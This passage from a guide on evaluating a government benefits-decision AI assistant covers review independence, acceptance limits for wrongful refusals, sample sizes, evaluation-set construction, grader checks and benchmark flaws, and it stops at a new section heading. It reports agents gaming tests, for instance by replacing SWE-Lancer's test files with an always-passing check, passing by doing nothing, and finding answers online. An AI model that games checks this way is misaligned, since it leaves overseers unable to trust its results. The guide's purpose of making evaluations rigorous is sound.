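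The guide lists previous work on the system, personal or institutional ties, and payment for the review as possible conflicts of interest, and it advises departments to be wary of reviewing each other's systems. It still allows payment, since a ban would make experts hard to find, but recommends a fair and documented fee. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch.

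In the United States, OMB requires less independence. The reviewer of an impact assessment works inside the agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. An insider knows the benefit rules and can get the files quickly, but may answer to the same managers who want to launch the system. OMB reduces this problem a little by requiring that the reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk, who must then sign the assessment.

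The rank of that person varies. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required no special approval at Levels I and II, approval by the deputy head (a department's most senior official) at Level III, and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV. The 15% deduction that moved the assistant from Level III to Level II would therefore have removed the need for the deputy head's approval.

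The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that an assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance before a system goes into use, which would partly close this gap. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior accountability among the improvements that followed in June 2025.

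OMB tells agencies to delegate risk acceptance to appropriate officials so that they can act quickly, but does not specify the officials' rank. It encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the programme's results. Such an official understands the consequences of a wrongful refusal but may also have promised savings from the assistant. For the highest tier, it would be better for the head of the agency to sign, since the head can more easily cancel a launch or pay for a delay.

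### When the agency cannot inspect the model

Agencies often buy AI as an online service and never see the model, its code or its training data. OMB still requires them to test it before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. They can send queries to the service and observe the outputs, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back.

Querying the service is usually the better choice. A vendor that receives 2,000 old applications with the correct decisions can adjust its product to them, or run the test several times and report the best result. If the agency sends the applications itself, it can keep the correct decisions private and see every output. The vendor may still be able to read the applications, so the agency needs to remove names or get contractual protection for the medical records. It should also record the version of the service, because the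 vendor might change the model between the test and the launch.

### Four stages for choosing tests

None of these rules lists tests for a benefits assistant. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 offers a method for drawing up such a list. An organisation tests its system through what NIST calls Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

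*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the four stages. In the first, "articulate and organize," the agency would state what it needs to know, such as whether the assistant causes eligible people to lose benefits. In the second, "define and construct," it would choose the measurements and prepare the old applications and the trial with caseworkers. In the third, "apply and measure," it would run these tests.

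In the last stage, "synthesize and interrogate", the agency would ask what the results show about its original question. For example, a low error rate on typed files would not answer that question for applicants whose doctors write by hand.

Marks points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, if the test counts only wrongful refusals, the supplier can pass by making the assistant refer every doubtful case to a specialist. An assistant that referred all 200,000 applications would never recommend a wrongful refusal, but it would be useless. The agency therefore needs to limit referrals as well.

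An organisation should set a minimum list of tests for each tier and use the four stages to decide what to add. Without a minimum, a team can choose only easy tests. NIST does not plan to fill this gap with its separate testing standard, which will not focus on specific methods. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, sees the framework's flexibility as part of its value and warns against standardising it. He has a point, since organisations can become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk.

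### What the ARIA pilot involved

NIST's ARIA pilot illustrates the work that a mixed set of tests requires. In the pilot, a meal planner looked riskiest in scripted tests, while a television chatbot looked riskiest with ordinary users. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious hazards. Television spoilers represented private or dangerous information, meals that broke a user's dietary rules represented failures of personalisation such as harmful bias, and false travel advice represented confident falsehoods. NIST (2025) counted a violation if an application released prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so an application could not pass by refusing to answer.

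*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single engineer typically ran the scripted prompts, while 51 red teamers tried to break the applications' rules and 19 field testers used them for everyday purposes. Both groups then filled in questionnaires. Greenberg and colleagues count 196 annotated sessions. NIST counts 508 annotated dialogues across the whole pilot, on which seven annotators made 1,582 annotations. That is a lot of dialogue to read for a small pilot, and too much for testing a tool that summarises meetings.

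The travel planner had the lowest risk scores of the three published examples, with 0.72 out of 10 in scripted tests, 2.36 in field testing and 2.88 in red teaming. Annotators found rule violations, unnatural dialogue and superfluous information in its conversations with people, though it would have looked almost faultless from the scripted tests alone.

Greenberg and colleagues took the worst of each application's three results as its combined score, but they mostly averaged the answers within each kind of test, and an average can hide a bad result. In the meal planner's scripted test, the annotators' answers gave a risk of 9.00 for basic functionality and 7.00 for the quality of responses, but three lower figures brought the average down to 6.30. If the agency averaged across hazards in the same way, good results on privacy could offset wrongful refusals, so a system should have to pass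 on each serious hazard separately.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the meal planner did so much worse in the scripted test than in users' opinions. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may have handled single automated prompts badly, or the script may have been unlike real use. The pilot's results are not enough to tell which is right. A testing plan should specify in advance what happens when tests disagree. For a high-tier system, release should wait until a further test explains the worst result.

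The pilot also shows how much a result can depend on the grader, the person or program that scores the answers. In the uncalibrated annotations of whether an application had broken its rules, NIST counted 185 yes, 445 no and 111 undecided. The calibrated count was 49 yes and 218 no. Excluding the undecided answers, the violation rate is 29% in the first count and 18% in the second. The two counts may not cover the same dialogues, but if the maximum allowed violation rate were 20%, the first would be a fail and the second a pass. An acceptance criterion is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who will grade the answers, by what rules, and how to count the undecided ones.

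NIST set no pass mark for the pilot. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the evaluation plan stresses that ARIA is not a certification programme, and that later versions will let agencies adapt the scores to their own risk tolerance. Greenberg and colleagues also decline to rank the models because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. Agencies should therefore treat a score of 6.30 as a reason to investigate, not as a fail.

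### One wrongful refusal in a thousand

Suppose that the benefits agency decides to accept at most one wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications after all safeguards. With 200,000 applications, the limit is

200,000 × 0.001 = 200 wrongful refusals a year.

The figure of one in 1,000 is a judgement about how many people the agency is prepared to leave without money they are entitled to, rather than the result of a formula. The head of the agency should make that judgement openly and give reasons. Simple arithmetic then turns the figure into limits for the parts of the process.

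Let *e* be the share of the 120,000 eligible applicants for whom the assistant recommends refusal, and *c* the catch rate, the share of those errors that caseworkers notice and correct. The system passes if

120,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*) ≤ 200.

| Catch rate | Highest permitted *e* | Wrong refusal recommendations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% | 200 |
| 50% | 0.33% | 400 |
| 80% | 0.83% | 1,000 |
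| 90% | 1.67% | 2,000 |

The assistant in the earlier example had an error rate of 1%, and caseworkers caught 50% of the errors, leaving 600 wrongful refusals a year, three times the limit. It could pass if the supplier cut the error rate to 0.33%, or if caseworkers caught 83% of the errors.

The formula covers only refusals that begin with a wrong recommendation, but caseworkers can also refuse an eligible person whom the assistant assessed correctly. The harm to the applicant is the same, so the criterion should count both. If caseworkers cause 50 such refusals, the assistant's share of the limit falls to 150 and its highest permitted error rate, at a catch rate of 50%, falls to 0.25%. Appeals should not count as a safeguard here, because someone who wins an appeal may already have spent months without the money.

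The word "wrongful" needs a definition too. If the experts who set the correct answers are mistaken about one case in 100, a set of 1,000 cases will contain about ten wrong answers, ten times the number of errors the criterion allows. The agency could ask two experts to decide each case independently and a third to settle disagreements. It would then count a refusal as wrongful only if the evidence in the file clearly supported the claim, and report borderline cases separately.

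An overall limit also allows errors to fall unfairly on one group. If all 200 wrongful refusals fell on a group of 4,000 applicants with rare diseases, 5% of the group would wrongly lose their benefits and the assistant would still pass. A second limit for each large enough group, say three in 1,000, would prevent this.

### Is the limit fair to the assistant?

Suppose that without the assistant, the agency's caseworkers wrongly refuse five applicants in 1,000, or 1,000 people a year. An assistant that reduced the total to 600 would fail the criterion, but rejecting it would leave 400 more people a year without benefits. The Frontier Model Forum recommends evaluating marginal risk, the risk that a system adds compared with existing alternatives. Its recommendation is mainly aimed at large-scale threats such as biological weapons, but the reasoning also applies here. OMB similarly requires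 agencies to compare a high-impact system's expected benefits with their existing processes, and to consider the effects of using AI and of not using it.

Two reasons support holding the assistant to a higher standard than the caseworkers. Its errors are likely to fall on the same kinds of applicants in every office, as the previous section explained. Offices could also reduce wrongful refusals without AI. If a second caseworker reread every refusal and caught 60% of the wrongful ones, 400 would remain, fewer than the assistant's 600.

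If the manual process wrongly refused only one applicant in 2,000, or 100 people a year, a limit of one wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications would allow the assistant to double that number. The agency should therefore also require that the assistant wrongly refuse no more applicants than the manual process does.

The manual rate is five in 1,000, so the limit of one in 1,000 is a good target but hard to defend as a condition for any use. If the assistant clearly beats both the manual process and a second reading but misses the target, the head of the agency could approve a limited release, publish the reasons and set a date for reaching 200. Raising the threshold after the test would hide the shortfall.

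All of this depends on knowing the manual error rate, and appeals are a poor guide to it. Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and some who do appeal win because they send new evidence the caseworker never saw. Having experts re-decide a random sample of old applications would be more reliable. They should use the same files and the same definition of "wrongful" as in the assistant's test, and should not see the original decision. The agency should do this before launch, because once every office uses the assistant, there will be no purely manual decisions left to sample.

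### Tests by tier and stage

The table applies these choices to the agency's two systems, with the assistant in the high tier and the meeting tool in the low tier. Except for the limit on wrongful refusals, the figures are examples, and an agency would have to set its own.

| Stage | High tier: benefits assistant | Low tier: meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The agency lists the hazards and sets a criterion for each. An outside expert checks the tier. The head of the agency approves the limit on wrongful refusals. | The owner writes a one-page description. Someone outside the project confirms the tier. |
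| Data | Experts re-decide a random sample of manual decisions to find the existing error rate. Staff check that the test cases include handwritten letters and rare conditions. | Staff collect the notes of twenty ordinary meetings. |
| Build | The supplier reruns ordinary cases and earlier failures after each change and gives the agency the results. | The supplier runs its usual tests. |
| Pre-release | An independent team tests the frozen version on cases the supplier has not seen. A red team tries hidden instructions and buried evidence. Caseworkers decide files that contain planted errors. Staff practise switching the assistant off. **Pass:** at most 1 wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications, and no more than in the manual process; at most 3 per 1,000 in any large group; at most 15% of applications referred. The head of the agency signs. | Two employees compare twenty summaries with the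 notes and try to open an applicant's file with the tool. **Pass:** no invented decisions and no access to applicants' files. The team leader signs. |
| Limited release | One office uses the assistant. Experts re-decide a sample of its cases and a sample from a similar office without the assistant. **Pass:** the same limits as before release. | One team uses the tool for a week. **Pass:** chairs report no serious error that they could not easily correct. |
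| Full operation | Experts re-decide a random sample of refusals every month. Staff track referrals, appeals and reversed decisions by group. | The owner reads complaints and confirms once a year that the use has not changed. |
| Change | The independent team repeats the pre-release tests for a new model or legal rule. After smaller changes, it repeats those that the change could affect. | Staff repeat the twenty summaries for a new model. A new use needs a new tier. |
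| Retirement | Caseworkers process a week's applications without the assistant. Staff retrieve a sample of old recommendations for appeals. **Pass:** no growing backlog and no missing records. | The owner checks that staff can still open the old summaries. |

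## Building evaluation sets that others can rerun

The agency can apply its limit of one wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications only if it knows which refusals in a test are wrongful, so it needs an evaluation set whose correct answers it can defend. Other people must also be able to use the set, because the supplier, an outside expert or an appeal tribunal may want to check the result a year later.

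Others can check an agency's test result in several ways. Someone can rerun the test with the same cases, assistant version and settings, which mainly shows whether the agency reported its result correctly. Another team can try to reproduce the result on its own computers from the agency's written instructions, which will fail if the original team relied on an unrecorded setting. Or someone can try to confirm the finding with new applications of the same kind. Suppose the assistant recommended refusal for three of 1,000 eligible applicants in the test. A perfect rerun would give three again even if those 1,000 files happened to be unusually easy. The NIST report AI 800-3, which Future Ethics summarises, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (a shared evaluation set for comparing models) from its accuracy in general.

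### Defining what the set measures

NIST announced its draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what the definition leaves out, and measure each component separately.

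The agency has already defined most of the measure for the assistant's most serious hazard. It is the share of eligible applicants for whom the assistant recommends refusal, counting only files that clearly supported the claim. The definition should also require experts to judge each file as it stood on the decision date, under the rules then in force. Otherwise, a specialist's letter that arrived two months later would make a reasonable recommendation look like an error.

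A wrong recommendation can come from misreading a document or from misapplying a rule. To find out which, the agency could run some cases twice, once with the scanned letters and once with accurate typed copies. If the error disappears with the typed copy, the supplier should work on the scanner.

The network's guide is for evaluators who use existing tests and does not cover building new ones. A public benchmark is unlikely to contain one country's disability rules and its doctors' handwriting, so the agency has to do most of the work of building tests itself.

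### Choosing the cases

The main part of the set should be a random sample of last year's applications, with every scanned page kept as it arrived. Appeal cases come with a tribunal's decision, but they are not typical of other applications.

Old files also need preparation before they can be used as tests. If the decision letter is still in the folder, the assistant can copy the answer. An assistant that checks whether a medical certificate is still valid will reject most certificates from last year unless the test sets the assistant's clock back. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists past dates among the faults in a test of customer-service agents, because they made some requested actions impossible.

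A random sample contains few rare cases. If 4,000 of the 200,000 applicants have rare diseases, a sample of 2,000 files will include about 40 of them. The agency can add more, along with extra handwritten letters and files with missing pages, provided it labels each group and keeps the groups apart when it calculates the overall rate. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends refusal for 5% of eligible applicants with rare diseases and 0.5% of the others, and that rare diseases are equally common among eligible applicants. The real overall rate is

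0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.59%.

If the set contains 1,600 ordinary cases and 400 rare ones, and the agency simply pools them, it gets

0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.4%.

The pooled figure is more than twice the real one. Weighting each group by its share of real applications corrects this. Cases that staff invent and failures that a red team discovers have no such share, so they belong in separate groups that don't count towards the overall rate.

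### Expert labels and disagreement

Experts can label the cases the same way they re-decide old applications to find the manual error rate. They should not see the assistant's output or one another's answers. They also need a third option besides "eligible" and "not eligible", because some files don't contain enough evidence for either.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) used a similar procedure to label 2,264 actions by AI agents that operate computers to carry out multi-step tasks. One experienced annotator removed uninformative steps, three others labelled the rest independently, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84.

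Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance. The version for two people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Say that two experts judge 1,000 applications, leaving aside the unclear ones. Both find 560 eligible and 340 not eligible, and they disagree on 100. They agree on 90%. The first expert called 62% eligible and the second 60%, so chance alone would produce agreement on

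0.62 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.40 = 52.4%.

Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524) = 0.79, which is fairly good. In a group where nearly everyone qualifies, the experts could agree on 97% of cases and still have a kappa below 0.4, because two people who almost always answer "eligible" would agree on most cases by chance. The agency should report both percent agreement and kappa for each group.

Low agreement usually means the instructions are unclear. If the experts disagree mainly about pain that comes and goes, they should discuss the rule, rewrite the instructions and label those cases again. A third expert can decide any remaining disputes. A majority vote is quicker, but it makes a two-to-one split look as certain as a unanimous label. The agency should therefore also keep the original answers.

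High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two experts who trained in the same office may share a misunderstanding of the law, so a lawyer from outside the agency could check a sample of the labels. A final review of each case is also worth the time. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents deal with emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and found that 101 needed correction.

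### Checking the grader

A simple program can compare the assistant's recommendation with the experts' label, but it can't detect whether the written explanation contains an invented medical fact. People could read every explanation, but for thousands of cases the agency would probably want an AI model to do the grading, and that model needs its own test.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for building financial spreadsheets, shows how to test an AI grader. For each of 109 grading criteria, the researchers prepared a correct example and a copy with a deliberate fault that was clear but not trivial to spot. They ran the grader three times on each version. The grader wrongly failed the correct example in 1 of 327 verdicts (0.31%) and missed the fault in 11 of 327 (3.4%).

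Those rates are low, but they can still distort the measurement of a rare error. Suppose that 33 of 10,000 explanations contain an invented fact. A grader with the same error rates would flag about 32 of them, along with about 31 correct explanations, so the measured rate would be nearly double the real one. The agency can avoid most of this error by having experts read every flagged explanation. The experts also need to read a random sample of the unflagged explanations to estimate how many invented facts the grader misses.

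Because the planted faults may differ from the assistant's real ones, the researchers also tested their grader on work that agents had actually produced. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that the human check should use examples that played no part in refining the grader's instructions, because the instructions may suit the examples used to refine them and few others.

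*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that nobody has published a comparison of the AI grader in WebArena, a widely used test of agents on websites, with human judgement. Exact matching does not guarantee correct grading either. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 "fail" verdicts from five benchmarks and found 23 of them wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in seven the task was broken. The agency should audit passes as well, since a wrongful refusal that the grader marks as correct is the more dangerous mistake.

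### How flawed sets mislead

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill, or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that could not reliably recognise success, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% by replacing the test files with a check that always succeeds. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because live websites had changed, which understated one agent's score in that part by 28 percentage points.

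In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy and changes a database. In some of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so a program that returned only empty responses passed those tasks. It succeeded on 38% of all the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

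Agents failed other τ-bench tasks despite doing nothing wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined the records of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks and found errors in 25 of them. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. After they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The real improvement may be smaller, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed and so was more likely to find undeserved failures than undeserved passes.

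*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) leaves out 24 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found faulty. A comparison of the full set with the remaining 26 tasks showed that the faults had also distorted a measure of whether agents can tell when they are likely to be wrong. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. If the benefits assistant refers cases when its confidence is low, a faulty answer key could lead the supplier to make it refer far more people than necessary.

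Sierra created τ-bench, and its *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* describes fixes the company has since made with help from users. But such problems are hard to remove completely. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in the successor, τ²-bench, where the reference solution makes no change to the database, so the check can't distinguish a correct run from one that does nothing.

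The agency can look for similar faults before it tests the real assistant. It could first run a dummy assistant that approves everyone. With 120,000 eligible applicants out of 200,000, this dummy would be right 60% of the time. It would never recommend a wrongful refusal, so the set must also measure wrongful approvals. A second dummy could return the experts' own labels. If it scored less than 100%, the fault would have to be in the grader or the files.

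Pilot runs will reveal more errors, but correcting them can introduce bias, because the team may fix only the cases that hurt its favoured product. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, addressed this by revising its tests after trial runs and then freezing them. All 11 agent configurations then attempted the 110 tasks again, and only the new attempts counted. The researchers also graded deliberately broken solutions to see how many faults their tests could detect.

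### What to freeze and record

After the pilot, the agency should freeze the set and record everything that could change the result.

| Item | What to record for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| Data | Version number, checksum, labels, and the reason for each excluded case |
| Model | Exact version, the company that hosts it, and the test date |
| Prompts | The full instructions to the model, including any examples |
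| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and level of reasoning effort |
| Tools | Versions of the scanner software and rules database, and whether the model had internet access |
| Software environment | Versions of the test code and its libraries, and the hardware if known |
| Grader | Program or model version, grading instructions, and results of the human check |
| Logs | Every input, output and grading decision |

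A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a different code, so anyone with the checksum can tell whether they have the same data. It doesn't measure the quality of the labels. It is useful only if the agency stores it where the people who edit the file can't replace it, for example with the auditor.

When someone finds a wrong label, the agency should correct it, give the set a new version number and run the previous assistant on the new version as well. Otherwise, a higher score caused by the corrected labels can be mistaken for an improvement in the assistant. For example, after Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in its test of command-line agents, the score of one combination of agent and model improved by 12.1%.

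An agency that uses a model through an online service can't freeze the model. The International Network warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts, for instance because some store its numbers with less precision to save money. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep the tested version available for a stated period and announce any change in how it runs the model.

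### Why the same settings can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same output every time.

In practice, identical requests to a language model often produce different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why in September 2025. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that the researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and received 80 different outputs, all of which were the same for the first 102 tokens before diverging.

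Outputs can vary because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 0.1. Services process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. The researchers quoted by Willison (2025) say outputs vary mainly because the load on the service, and with it the batch size, keeps changing. The resulting differences in token scores are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

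So the assistant's answer about one applicant could depend on how many other requests arrived at the same time. Often only the wording will change, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy on the same test at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. The agency should repeat its test and count how often the recommendation itself changes.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and used a simple measure of consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which the system succeeds on a case, its consistency on that case is

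(2*p* − 1)².

The result is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It drops to 0.36 if four succeed and to 0.04 if three do. The average over all cases shows whether errors are stable or random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails on different tasks each time. If the assistant always misreads letters from one hospital, for example, the agency can send those files straight to a caseworker.

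Engineers can remove this variation by making the order of calculation independent of the batch, although the repeated answers may still be wrong. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this change slowed its software by about 34% on average. That slowdown is acceptable for finding a bug or settling a dispute about one case. But using the repeatable mode for the release test would be misleading if the live service runs in the ordinary mode, because the test would hide variation that applicants will experience.

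### Sealed and open sets

A set that anyone can download is easy to rerun, but its cases may contaminate the training data of later models. Agents can also find the answers online during the test, and Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that did this on one benchmark. A supplier can learn the cases too if the agency sends them through the supplier's own service, where they may remain in the logs.

Sealing the set reduces these risks but makes errors harder to find. Independent researchers found the faults in τ-bench because they could read its tasks and answers. If the agency seals its set, a wrong label could count against every supplier for years without anyone outside noticing.

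The agency can't publish the test set because medical files have to stay private. It can publish the labelling instructions, the number of cases in each group, how closely the experts agreed and a few invented examples. An outside expert can inspect the sealed cases in a secure room and rerun the test there. Some readers will still have to trust that expert, but that seems acceptable if it keeps the supplier from studying the test in advance.

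### Three sets for one assistant

A single set can't serve both for improving the assistant and for judging it. The benefits agency could divide its cases as follows.

The supplier uses the development set in its daily work, seeing the cases and the correct answers, studying the errors and running the set as often as it likes. A high score on this set is weak evidence, because the supplier has been adjusting the assistant to those cases.

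An independent team keeps the held-out release set and runs it only on a frozen version. The supplier learns whether the version passed and how it did in each group, but not which cases it got wrong. The number of attempts also needs a limit. If each version had an independent 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five passed would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the agency has to reveal a failed case so that the supplier can fix a serious fault, the case moves to the development set and a new one replaces it.

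Every few months, experts label a set of recent applications. This refreshed set shows whether the release result still holds. A much worse score than on the release set could mean that the supplier has fitted the assistant to the release set, or that applications have changed. To find out which, the agency can label some unused files from the same period as the release set. If the assistant does badly on those too, the release set has probably leaked or the supplier has learned too much about it from repeated attempts. If the assistant does well on them, applications have probably changed.

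The International Network suggests a different three-way split for evaluators who adapt an existing test: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. The agency's arrangement uses the development set for both exploration and tuning. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the release set may need to be much larger because rare errors take many cases to measure.

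Whatever their sizes, the sets should not overlap. Overlap is harder to avoid when people apply again after a refusal. If a person's first application is in the development set and the second is in the release set, the assistant may already have processed most of the evidence. The agency should assign each person to one set, along with all of that person's applications.

### NIST's sealed tests

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that keeps test data away from model developers (NIST, 2026). Organisations can submit private datasets to find out how well models perform on them, and developers can submit models for a neutral test. NIST runs the models in its own closed environment and plans to publish the scores, with their uncertainty, on a leaderboard.

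The programme started with three tests, covering image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of datasets and tasks, and eventually to make it secure enough for sensitive government data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports the agency's warning that results on so few datasets should not be taken to predict performance across all real-world uses.

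The benefits agency might one day submit a sample of its applications to AITE and learn which models read them best. That would help it choose a supplier, although AITE tests only models, not complete systems like the assistant.

### What published results leave out

Most public test results don't contain enough information for anyone to rerun them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results and shows what is missing from each. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic item needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature setting or the form of the prompt. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the system looks for.

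Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. Some of those differences may come from legitimate choices, such as giving a model more time to reason, but readers can't tell without the settings.

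A buyer can't assume that testers kept records they haven't published, though they may have. In direct comparisons between developers' own reports and those of outsiders, the developers had filled in none of the basic fields and the outsiders 16.6%. The agency should therefore make the full test record a condition of the contract, and ask for it before the supplier runs the test, because nobody can reconstruct a forgotten setting afterwards. For the meeting tool, the agency only needs a shared folder with the twenty sets of notes, the summaries, the tool's version and the two employees' marks.

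## How many test cases and repeat runs are needed

The head of the benefits agency sets a limit of one wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications before testing begins. Suppose the agency runs 500 old applications through the assistant and its caseworkers and finds no wrongful refusals. This doesn't show that the system meets the limit, because a system that wrongly refused one applicant in 500, twice the limit, would have a 37% chance of the same result.

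### Testing without a failure

If each application has the same probability *p* of ending in a wrongful refusal, and the cases are independent, the probability that *n* randomly chosen applications include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agency can choose *n* so that a system exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.001, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the agency needs 2,995 applications. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives the rule of thumb *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*. Passing a test of this size is what people usually mean by showing something "with 95% confidence". It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% probability of being within the limit, because that probability also depends on what the agency knew before the test.

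The agency can allow a failure if it tests more cases.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases with no failure | Cases with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The team has to choose the column before the test. If it extends the test to 4,740 cases only after finding one failure in the first 2,995, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

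Many well-known tests are too small to rule out failure rates above one in 1,000. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight test suites that developers cite as evidence of safety, the largest with 2,100 cases. Seven had the 299 cases needed to rule out rates above one in 100, but none had the 2,995 needed for one in 1,000. A test with no failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, rules out only rates above one in 174.

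A small test that allows no failures protects applicants, but it may also reject an assistant that would have helped them. An assistant whose true wrongful-refusal rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a wrongful refusal. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the agency would need roughly 19,400 applications and would allow up to 12 wrongful refusals.

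The agency can save some work by testing only eligible applicants' cases, since only eligible people can be wrongly refused. The limit then becomes 200 in 120,000, or one in 600, and 1,796 cases are enough. If the agency uses a random sample of all applications instead, experts need to examine only those that end in refusal, perhaps 1,200 of the 2,995. They should also receive some approvals, so that they can't assume every file was a refusal. A test of the assistant alone could be smaller still if caseworkers catch some of its errors.

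When failures occur, the agency should report a confidence interval, which is the range of true failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. Three failures in 1,000 cases give an observed rate of 0.3%, with an exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.87%.

With so few permitted failures, one grading mistake can decide the outcome. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that adjusts the pass threshold to account for an AI grader's errors. This works only if the agency has estimated those errors well.

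The plan's other criterion, that the assistant must wrongly refuse no more people than the manual process does, can require even more cases. Suppose the true rates of wrongful refusal are three in 1,000 with the assistant and five in 1,000 without it. The agency would need about 12,300 applications from each process for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both processes on the same applications could reduce that number if both tend to wrongly refuse the same people.

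### Five groups of applicants

A clean result on 2,995 random cases supports a claim about applicants as a whole. If the same limit must hold in each of five groups, each group needs its own 2,995 cases, or 14,975 in total. Applicants with rare diseases make up 2% of the total, so a random sample of 2,995 would include only about 60 of them. A clean result on 60 cases rules out only rates above 4.9%.

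Testing against the plan's looser limit for large groups, three wrongful refusals in 1,000, requires 998 cases per group, or 4,990 for all five. For people with rare diseases, 998 cases is about a quarter of a year's applications, and the stricter limit would require three-quarters.

Each extra group gives a good assistant another chance to fail the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of no failures in one group of 2,995 cases, but a 22% chance of none across all five groups. The agency could allow a failure or two in each group and test more cases to compensate. It should also define the groups in advance, because merging a small group with a large one after the test can hide a failing result.

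### Related cases carry less information

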